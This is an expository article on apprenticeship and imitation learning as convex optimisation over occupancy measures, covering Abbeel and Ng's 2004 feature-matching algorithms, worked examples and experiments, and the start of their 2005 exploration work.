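# Imitation Learning as a Convex Problem: Apprenticeship Learning from Abbeel and Ng to Convex Markov Decision Processes

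## Policies, occupancy measures and the convex set they form

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from examples of an expert doing it, without being given a goal or score. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to give the expert's response in each situation. Apprenticeship learning, which dates from 2004, compares where the agent and the expert spend their time over a whole run, and what they do there. The agent adjusts its behaviour until its long-run pattern of visits resembles the expert's. The patterns an agent can achieve in a given environment form a convex set, and the usual measures of mismatch between two patterns are convex functions, so imitation becomes a convex optimisation problem, a kind that mathematicians understand well.

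### A task whose reward is hard to write down

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Good behaviour is whatever collects the largest total reward. This function can be hard to specify, even for a familiar task like driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

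Later evidence supports them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could estimate the total reward for a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and for a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher total in seven of the nine. They also calculated the crash rate below which each function favours driving over staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards, and designers may deliberately set low penalties for collisions so that the learner does not learn never to move. Still, specialists wrote these functions, and all eight teams that described their process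 had tuned them by trial and error.

Demonstrating good driving is much easier than scoring it. Specifying precisely what a learner should take from the demonstration requires a model of the task.

### The decision process and the policy

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start distribution ρ(s), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Here ρ(s) is the probability that a run begins in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a driving task, the state might record the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby cars. An MDP usually also has a reward r(s, a), which the agent does not see in imitation learning.

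A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if these probabilities do not change over time. With a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, a reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward at step 0. If γ = 0.5, the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2, and most of that total comes from the first few steps. If γ = 0.99, the weights shrink more slowly and add up to 100.

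The expert follows some policy, and the learner sees only recorded runs, each a sequence of alternating states and actions beginning with a start state. Abbeel and Ng treat the expert as trying to maximise a hidden reward, though it may not succeed.

### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure d records the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), with t running from 0 to infinity.

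The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the numbers (1 − γ)γᵗ form a probability distribution over time steps, the geometric distribution. If a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, the share d(s, a) is the probability that it stops just after the agent takes action a in state s.

The expected return of a policy, scaled by the same factor, is a simple function of d. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) · r(s, a). Weight this by (1 − γ)γᵗ, add over all steps, and change the order of the two sums. What then multiplies each r(s, a) is exactly d(s, a), so

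return = Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a) = r·d.

The return is linear in d and depends on the policy only through d, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. This makes it possible to imitate an expert without knowing the reward, because a learner that reproduces the expert's d does as well as the expert whatever the hidden reward is. If the match is only approximate and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the two returns differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

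The learner can estimate the expert's occupancy measure, d_E, directly from the recordings. Each visit to a state-action pair at step t adds (1 − γ)γᵗ to that pair's total, and the learner averages these totals over the recordings. The recordings must be longer when γ is closer to 1. The first ten steps carry 99.9 per cent of the total weight at γ = 0.5, but less than 10 per cent at γ = 0.99.

### Which occupancy measures an agent can achieve

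An agent cannot choose its shares of time freely. It has to get from place to place by the transitions that the environment offers, and a car that never leaves the slow lane spends no time overtaking. The flow constraints express this. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′), and no d(s, a) may be negative. The left side is the share of time spent in s, whatever the action. The first term on the right is the contribution of runs that begin in s, since step 0 has weight 1 − γ. The last term collects arrivals: each pair (s′, a′) passes on its own share, times the chance that it leads to s, times γ because the arrival comes one step later. In short, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it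 leaves.

Separating step 0 from the later steps in the definition of d gives the equation. Summing it over all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ · total, so the total must be 1, and the shares need no separate constraint to sum to 1.

Going from an occupancy measure back to a policy takes one division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

This is the fraction of the time spent in s that goes to action a. The formula is undefined in a state with no visits, where any choice of action fits the occupancy measure. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) makes all actions equally likely there. An imitator cannot learn from d_E what the expert would do in a state the expert never enters.

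Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that the flow constraints are the whole story: every d that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, namely the one the division gives. The proof is short. Fix that policy π. Then d solves the system of linear equations

d(s, a) = π(a | s) · [(1 − γ) · ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′)],

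and so does the true occupancy measure of π. Because γ is below 1, the system has only one solution, so the two must be the same. (Syed and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ and count expected discounted visits, which sum to 1/(1 − γ). Nothing else changes.)

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set because the flow constraints are linear, so any weighted average of two vectors that satisfy them also satisfies them, and an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative. A convex set with flat faces and finitely many corners is a polytope, hence the name occupancy polytope. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) credits the result to Derman in 1970. The corners come from the deterministic policies, which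 always take the same action in a given state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the whole set as all weighted averages of those corners.

### A two-state example

Take two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest without fail. Every run starts in A, and γ = 0.5. The flow constraints are then

d(A, stay) + d(A, switch) = 0.5 + 0.5 · [d(A, stay) + d(B, switch)]

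d(B, stay) + d(B, switch) = 0.5 · [d(A, switch) + d(B, stay)].

A policy that always stays spends all its time in A, so its shares of time in A and B are (1, 0). A policy that switches immediately and then stays in B spends step 0, which has weight 0.5, in A and all later steps in B, so its shares are (0.5, 0.5).

Two natural ways to find a midpoint between these policies give different results. We can average the occupancy measures, which gives state shares of (0.75, 0.25), or average the action probabilities, so that the agent in A switches with probability 1/2 at each step.

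| Policy | Chance of switching in A | d(A, stay) | d(A, switch) | d(B, stay) | d(B, switch) | Shares in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Switch, then stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Average of the two occupancy measures | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Average of the action probabilities | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | (2/3, 1/3) |
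| Always switch | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | (2/3, 1/3) |

The third row corresponds to a mixed policy. Abbeel and Ng combine two policies this way, tossing a coin once at the start of a run and following the chosen policy throughout. By linearity, the mixed policy's occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures. Syed and colleagues showed how to replace any mixed policy with a single stationary one by averaging the occupancy measures and dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state. Here the stationary policy leaves A with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. This is below 1/2 because runs that stay spend twice as much discounted time in A as runs that leave, so they account for two-thirds of the discounted time spent there.

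An agent that tosses its coin again at every step gets repeated chances to leave A, so it spends more of its time in B. If it switches with probability p in A and then stays in B, it is still in A at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Its share of time in A is 1/(1 + p), which is 2/3 for p = 1/2.

The table also shows that the polytope is a triangle, with corners at the first, second and last rows. There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because an agent that stays in A never uses its rule for B. The average of the occupancy measures is the midpoint of one side. Every other policy that stays in B also lies on that side, but averaging action probabilities gives a different point from averaging occupancy measures.

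### Convex functions and the problem of imitation

A function f is convex if its value at an average of two points is never more than the average of its values there:

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y), for every λ between 0 and 1.

The graph of a convex function is bowl-shaped or flat. Any local minimum of such a function over a convex set is also a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one. Suppose that some point is the best in its neighbourhood and that a better one exists far away. The straight line towards the better point stays inside the set, and by the convexity inequality the function is lower a short step along it, which contradicts the assumption.

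A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Common norms include the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the straight-line length, and the largest absolute value of any entry. The last two properties make every norm convex, so the distance ‖d − d_E‖ is a convex function of d. Measures of mismatch that are not norms can also be convex, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

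In the example, the return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. Suppose that the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. The two starting policies have returns of 0 and 0.5. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a return of 0.25, halfway between the two, as linearity requires, but averaging their action probabilities gives 1/3. As a function of p, the return is p/(1 + p), which is concave. If the reward is in A instead, the return is 1/(1 + p), which is convex.

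The mismatch with the expert is not a convex function of the policy either. Suppose the expert always stays, and distance is the sum of absolute differences between state shares. Then "always stay" is at distance 0 and "switch, then stay in B" is at distance 1. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a distance of 0.5, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy at distance 2/3, which is above the halfway value and so violates convexity. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use the term hidden convexity for a problem that is generally non-convex over policies but becomes convex after a change of variables to d.

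The occupancy measures that an agent can achieve form a convex set, and the distance from any of them to the expert's is a convex function. Imitation means finding the achievable measure closest to the expert's and recovering a policy from it. The problem of minimizing any convex function over this set is called a convex MDP, the general class that Zahavy and colleagues study.

The change of variables has drawbacks. An agent can change d only by changing its policy, as *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) notes, and writing down the flow constraints requires knowing the transition probabilities. There is also one unknown for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a realistic description of traffic. Many methods therefore adjust the policy directly. Belomestny and colleagues report that such methods can still reach the global optimum under suitable assumptions,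 and direct adjustment works in the two-state example because the mismatch falls steadily as p goes to 0. There is less assurance when the policy is a neural network. Milosevic and Scherf describe the map from network parameters to occupancy as highly non-convex and expect only a local optimum. Abbeel and Ng instead kept the problem manageable by matching the expert's expected totals for a short list of known features, each of which is a linear function of d.

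## 2004: Abbeel and Ng match the expert's feature expectations

When Abbeel and Ng wrote their paper, there were two main ways to learn from demonstrations without a reward. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains them. Abbeel and Ng used the tools of IRL without aiming to recover the expert's reward function. Their algorithm tries one reward function after another, and its guarantee holds even if none of them is the expert's.

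### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Most earlier systems used behaviour cloning, including ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau trained in 1989 to steer a vehicle along a road. A cloned policy can fail in states that the expert's demonstrations do not cover, because training ignores where each action leads. Abbeel and Ng mention one exception, a robot arm that Atkeson and Schaal trained in 1997 with a reward that penalised squared deviations from a demonstrated trajectory. This reward works when the task is to repeat a movement, but it would fail on a highway, where the traffic is different on every trip.

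Russell proposed IRL in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) developed it for MDPs in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Recovering a reward is attractive because it can remain useful outside the environment in which the expert acted. For example, a driving policy for one road network is of little use on another, but the preference for arriving quickly without a crash still applies.

Ng and Russell described every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the expert's policy is deterministic and fully known. It is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays: in any state, taking another action once and then returning to the policy must not earn more than following the policy throughout. Both totals are linear in the reward, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. If rewards depend only on the state and the expert always takes action 1, the inequalities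 are

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, Pₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the expected total discounted reward of the expert's policy from each starting state, and P₁ − Pₐ is the difference in transition probabilities between action 1 and action a.

The two-state example shows that many different rewards satisfy these inequalities. Suppose the policy switches from A to B immediately and then stays there, and the reward is x in A and y in B. With γ = 0.5, the policy earns y + 0.5y + 0.25y + … = 2y from B, and x + 0.5 · 2y = x + y from A. An agent that first stays in A for one more step earns x + 0.5(x + y) = 1.5x + 0.5y instead. The policy is at least as good if y ≥ x, and comparing the two actions in B gives the same condition. So every reward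 that is at least as high in B as in A makes this policy optimal, whether it is 1 in B and 0 in A, 100 and 0, or −4 and −5. This includes a reward of zero in both states, which makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate the theorem with a proof and note that infinitely many rewards, including zero, always satisfy it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not help. An algorithm also cannot safely rule out the zero reward, because, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, an agent with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences.

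Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by adding two preferences of their own, which The Gradient's 2018 introduction *Learning from humans* describes. They wanted the reward to separate the expert's action from the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and they penalised the sum of its absolute values so that most states would have a reward of zero. A linear program can handle both. But these preferences are a designer's tastes, not evidence about what the expert wants. Choi and Kim changed the first by adding up the margins over all alternative actions, because maximising the smallest margin can fail when there are several optimal policies.

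How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward is good enough for computing an optimal policy if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The zero reward fails this test because it makes every policy optimal.

IRL has a further difficulty when the expert is not optimal. In the two-state example, an expert might leave A with probability 1/3 at each step and then stay in B, which gives state shares of (0.75, 0.25). This expert uses both actions in A, so the policy is optimal only if both are equally good, which requires x = y. Every reward that explains the behaviour is therefore constant and makes all policies equally good, even though a learner could still imitate the behaviour.

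### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, φᵢ(s), each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where the weights w* are unknown but their absolute values sum to at most 1, so the reward stays between −1 and 1.

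The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The feature expectations μ(π) form a vector with k entries, one per feature. In terms of the occupancy measure, μ(π) is the sum of φ(s) · d(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Abbeel and Ng do not scale by 1 − γ, so the entries can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the entries, w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, even if they behave differently.

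An approximate match is enough. Suppose that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a straight-line distance of ε from the expert's, which we write μ_E. For every admissible weight vector w,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. It holds because the dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine is at most 1 in absolute value. The second holds because ‖w‖₂, the length of w, is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and that sum is at most 1 here.

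The bound holds for every admissible w, including the expert's unknown w, so the learner does not need to identify the right reward among the infinitely many that fit. The expert does not have to be optimal either. However, the bound limits the difference in both directions, so an apprentice that closely matches a mediocre expert will be about equally mediocre.

The guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the true reward also contains a part that no weighting of the features can express, Abbeel and Ng show that performance degrades in proportion to the largest value of that part. The constant of proportionality can be large. An unexplained reward of up to 0.01 in each state can raise or lower a policy's return by up to 0.01/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 1, so the learner's and expert's returns could differ by 2 because of it, where the largest possible return is 100. A separate feature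 for every state-action pair would allow the features to express any reward, but matching them would then mean matching the whole occupancy measure, with as many numbers to match as there are pairs.

### The max-margin algorithm

Given the transition probabilities or a simulator, an agent can run ordinary reinforcement learning on any reward we supply. Abbeel and Ng use this as a subroutine:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
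2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the widest margin t. That is, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every earlier policy j.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles IRL because it finds a reward under which the expert scores higher than the alternatives. The limit on the length of w makes this step a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell's version is a linear program.

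With two features, we can draw the expert and each policy as points in the plane. Step 2 looks for the separating line that leaves the widest gap, called the margin, between the expert and the policies found so far. The vector w is perpendicular to this line and points towards the expert's side. Support vector machines solve the same problem to separate two classes of data, so Abbeel and Ng could use existing software. This margin equals the distance from the expert to the convex hull of the policies' points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

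Step 4 then finds the achievable point furthest in the direction w. The expert's point is achievable, so the new point lies at least as far in that direction as the expert's. Adding it extends the hull towards the expert's point, and the next round measures any remaining gap.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no quadratic programming. It replaces the whole list of earlier policies with a single point μ̄, a weighted average of their feature expectations. At the start, μ̄ is the point of the initial policy. Each round takes the vector from μ̄ to the expert, μ_E − μ̄, as the weights of the reward. A feature that the current average has too little of gets a positive weight, and one that it has too much of gets a negative weight. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for this reward, with feature expectations μ_new. The algorithm then draws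 a line from μ̄ through μ_new and moves μ̄ to the point on it nearest to the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), with λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂².

It stops when μ̄ is within ε of the expert. (This is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method for minimising a convex function over a convex set.)

We can run the algorithm by hand on the two-state example. The features indicate which state the agent is in, so after scaling by 1 − γ the feature expectations are the state shares. The expert's shares are (0.75, 0.25). The initial policy always stays in A, so μ̄ starts at (1, 0).

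The vector from μ̄ to the expert is (−0.25, 0.25), so the first reward is −0.25 in A and 0.25 in B. The best response is to switch immediately and stay in B, which gives the point (0.5, 0.5). The step from μ̄ to this point is (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with (−0.25, 0.25) is 0.25 and its squared length is 0.5, so λ = 0.5. The new average is

μ̄ = (1, 0) + 0.5 · (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.75, 0.25),

exactly the expert's point. The next reward would be (0, 0), the distance is zero, and the algorithm stops.

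So the final reward is zero, the degenerate solution to the IRL problem. This is harmless, because a zero reward only means that no feature is left to correct. The earlier reward does not describe the expert either, since the best policy under it earns 0 and the expert earns −0.25 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = −0.125. It was useful only for producing a policy whose feature expectations lie on the other side of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantees depend on matching the feature expectations, and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

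### A mixture of policies or a human choice

The algorithm ends with a list of policies, none of which may behave like the expert. For any reward, some corner of the polytope is optimal, so reinforcement learning can always return a deterministic policy. But the expert can be anywhere in the polytope. In the example, the list contains "always stay" and "switch immediately", which are equally far from the expert.

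One way to finish is to mix the policies. A second quadratic program finds the weighted average of their points that is closest to the expert's, and the mixed policy uses those weights as the probabilities of picking each policy at the start of a run. In the example both weights are 0.5, and the mixed policy matches the expert's shares exactly. Its individual runs may still look nothing like the expert's, because half of them never leave A and the others leave immediately. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the average over runs. If that is not enough, Syed and colleagues' method converts the mixed policy to a stationary one, which in this example is the expert's own policy.

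The other way is to let a person choose. When the margin is at most ε, then for every admissible reward, including the true one, at least one policy on the list either falls short of the expert by no more than ε or does better. Which policy that is depends on the true reward, which the algorithm does not know. If the expert values time in B, "switch immediately" earns 0.5 against the expert's 0.25, but "always stay" earns nothing. If the expert values time in A, "always stay" is the better choice. A person can watch the candidates and judge which behavior is desirable. The person never has to look at more than k + 1 of them because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points.

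Mixing the policies needs no further human input and reproduces the expert's average behaviour, whether good or bad. Having a person choose one policy from the list can improve on the expert, but only if a policy on the list behaves well and the person can recognise good behaviour.

### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems about both versions of the algorithm. According to Theorem 1, the algorithm stops with a distance of at most ε after a number of iterations of order

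k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that every round of the projection method shrinks x, the distance from μ̄ to the expert's point, by at least a certain factor. The new policy goes as far as any policy can in the direction of the expert's point. That point is achievable, so the new policy's point lies at least x from μ̄ in that direction. It may also lie some distance h to the side. The line from μ̄ to the new point therefore deviates from the expert's direction by an angle whose sine is at most h/√(h² + x²), and the nearest point on the line is x times that sine away from the expert's point.

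The sideways distance cannot exceed the largest possible distance between two achievable points. Each of the k feature expectations lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so that distance is at most D = √k/(1 − γ). Hence

new distance / old distance ≤ D / √(D² + x²),

which is always below 1. (The lemma as printed has k in place of √k, but the theorem's final bound uses √k.) The nearest point also lies between μ̄ and the new point, so it is a genuine weighted average and some mixed policy achieves it. In the two-state example the sideways distance is zero, and one round is enough. In general, progress slows as x shrinks, because the factor gets closer to 1. The max-margin version does at least as well in each round, since it looks for the nearest point in the whole hull of earlier policies and not just on one line.

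Theorem 2 covers the number of demonstrations. The learner knows μ_E only from an average over m recorded runs. To return a policy within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its true mean. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each feature in turn and add up the k probabilities of a bad estimate. Half of ε covers the error in the estimate, and the other half covers the distance that remains when the algorithm stops. (An estimate from a few runs may not correspond to any achievable policy. The published proof assumes that it does, and a longer version of the paper deals with the other case.)

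The number of states does not appear in either bound, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy. This is the main advantage over a learner that must see what the expert does in every state. The numbers themselves are large, however. With k = 64 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, we get ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, so

m ≥ 128 / 0.01 · log(2560) ≈ 12,800 · 7.85 ≈ 100,000 demonstrations.

This gives a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, which is 100. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number required. With the same values, the shrinking factor gives a similarly conservative estimate of about 56,000 iterations, and each iteration requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

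### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment uses the same k and γ. The agent moves in the four compass directions on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of failing and producing a random move instead. The grid is divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, each with one feature that indicates whether the agent is in it. Each region's reward is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random positive number. The expert follows an optimal policy for these rewards, which are hidden from the learner.

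With the expert's feature expectations known exactly, both versions of the algorithm approached the expert at similar rates, and the projection version was slightly faster. The experiment ran for 30 iterations, far fewer than the theoretical bound of 56,000. The distances in Abbeel and Ng's plot are below 4 in the units of ε, well within the tolerance of 10.

They then varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared their algorithm with three simpler methods:

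- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and acts randomly elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy uses the same action probabilities throughout each region, equal to the expert's frequencies there.
- A majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region.

The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The mimic needed demonstrations that covered a large share of the 16,384 cells. The two regional policies did better than the mimic at first but never matched the expert, because a good policy must act differently in different parts of a region. When Abbeel and Ng gave their algorithm the regions with non-zero rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

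The experiment needed only a few demonstrations rather than the theorem's 100,000, partly because the theorem allows for features that vary independently and as widely as possible. In the gridworld, the agent is always in exactly one region, so the 64 shares of time sum to 1. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over m runs is then at most 1/√m on the scale of shares. With 400 runs, it is at most 0.05, half the tolerance in the calculation above. The theorem also requires a near-match for all admissible rewards, whereas the experiment tested one.

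The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in some ways. The algorithm had the exact transition probabilities, while the simpler methods used only the recordings. The true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features the algorithm received. Abbeel and Ng also scored it by the best policy on its final list. Someone who didn't know the true reward could only try to identify that policy by inspection. The experiment shows that knowledge of the environment and the relevant features can replace many demonstrations, but it does not test what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

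### Five ways to drive on a highway

The second experiment used a simulated highway with three lanes. The learner's car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Its five actions are to steer into one of the lanes or to drive on the verge on either side. Five of the 15 features describe the car's position across the road, and the other ten describe the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision.

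One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver keeps to the right and leaves the road to avoid cars in the right lane. The "right lane nasty" driver drives on the right-hand verge but comes back to hit cars in the right lane. The "middle lane" driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, crashing into any in the way. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and selected a policy by inspection.

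The table gives the percentage of time each of four features occurred, first for the demonstrator and then for the learned policy. The last column is the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the learned policy.

| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
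| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm reproduced the character of all five driving styles. It learned to hit other cars as readily as to avoid them. The nasty apprentice spent slightly more time in collisions than its teacher, but it matched the teacher's choice of lanes less closely, spending 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane compared with the teacher's 47 per cent.

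We should expect this from the guarantee, which is that the learned policy performs close to the expert under the expert's own reward, and a nasty driver's reward is higher for collisions. The algorithm has no way to distinguish a good demonstration from a bad one. A person selected the final policies, but chose them to match the demonstrated style, so the selection was no safeguard either.

The weights make intuitive sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The weight on collisions is negative for the two nice styles, positive for the two nasty styles, and close to zero for the middle-lane driver, who crashes out of indifference. Reading these weights before letting the car drive would have given someone a useful warning. But the two-state example shows that a reward from this process can completely misdescribe the expert, so such warnings are unreliable.

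The evidence is also limited because Abbeel and Ng had no true reward for these styles, so they could only compare features and watch videos. The features omit some of what they had listed as good driving, such as not changing lanes too often. A driver who weaves constantly between two lanes can spend the same share of time in each lane as one who changes once, halfway through. In 2008, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues moved from the simulator to a robotic car in a parking lot. Their algorithm, described in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, inferred trade-offs between driving costs from a few demonstrated trajectories.

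### A suggestion about visitation rates

Both versions of the algorithm match the expert's feature expectations indirectly, by repeatedly choosing a reward, solving a reinforcement learning problem and adjusting the reward based on the resulting policy. At the end of the paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested placing conditions directly on the learned policy's distribution of visits, using the dual of the linear program that finds an MDP's optimal policy. The dual, which Manne described in 1960, has the visitation rates of the state-action pairs as its unknowns. These rates are the occupancy measure up to scale, and the dual's constraints are the flow constraints. Abbeel and Ng thought exact solutions feasible only for small MDPs and knew of few methods for approximating the dual in large ones, so they left the idea for future work.

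## 2005 to 2010: Demonstrations in place of exploration, and autonomous helicopters

The 2004 algorithm handles an unknown reward, but it needs the transition probabilities or a simulator. For many machines, engineers can specify the task, such as hovering a helicopter over a given point, but don't know exactly how the machine will respond to the controls. The learner then has to find out by experience, which can destroy the machine. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) showed that a teacher's demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. Over the next five years, Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues used this idea to teach model helicopters aerobatics.

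### The cost of exploring

In 2002 Kearns and Singh published E³, an algorithm for learning in an unknown MDP. It repeatedly steers towards the state-action pairs it has modelled poorly. Once its model is accurate enough, it computes a good policy and follows it. E³ becomes nearly optimal in time polynomial in the number of states.

E³ would steer a real helicopter into unfamiliar states, including ones that lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened when a human pilot explored the helicopter's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

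A learner needs the transition probabilities to determine which occupancy measures are achievable. E³ explores until it has modeled the whole reachable part of the MDP. A demonstration gives the learner one achievable occupancy measure, along with data on the transitions that matter for achieving it.

### The loop

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows everything about the MDP except its transition probabilities. Runs last H steps without discounting, and each reward lies between 0 and R. Their algorithm has five steps:

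1. The teacher performs the task a number of times. Record the runs and average their total rewards.
2. Fit a model of the transitions to all the runs recorded so far.
3. Compute a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for this model.
4. Run the policy several times on the real system and average the total rewards.
5. If this average is at most α/2 below the teacher's, stop. Otherwise add the new runs to the data and return to step 2.

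Every policy in this loop is the learner's best attempt at the task, given the information it has. Control engineers already do something similar by hand. When a controller works in the simulator but fails on the real machine, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure.

### Why the failures run out

According to the theorem, the loop very probably stops after a polynomial number of rounds if there are enough demonstrations and enough test runs per policy. The final policy's expected total reward is then at most α below the teacher's.

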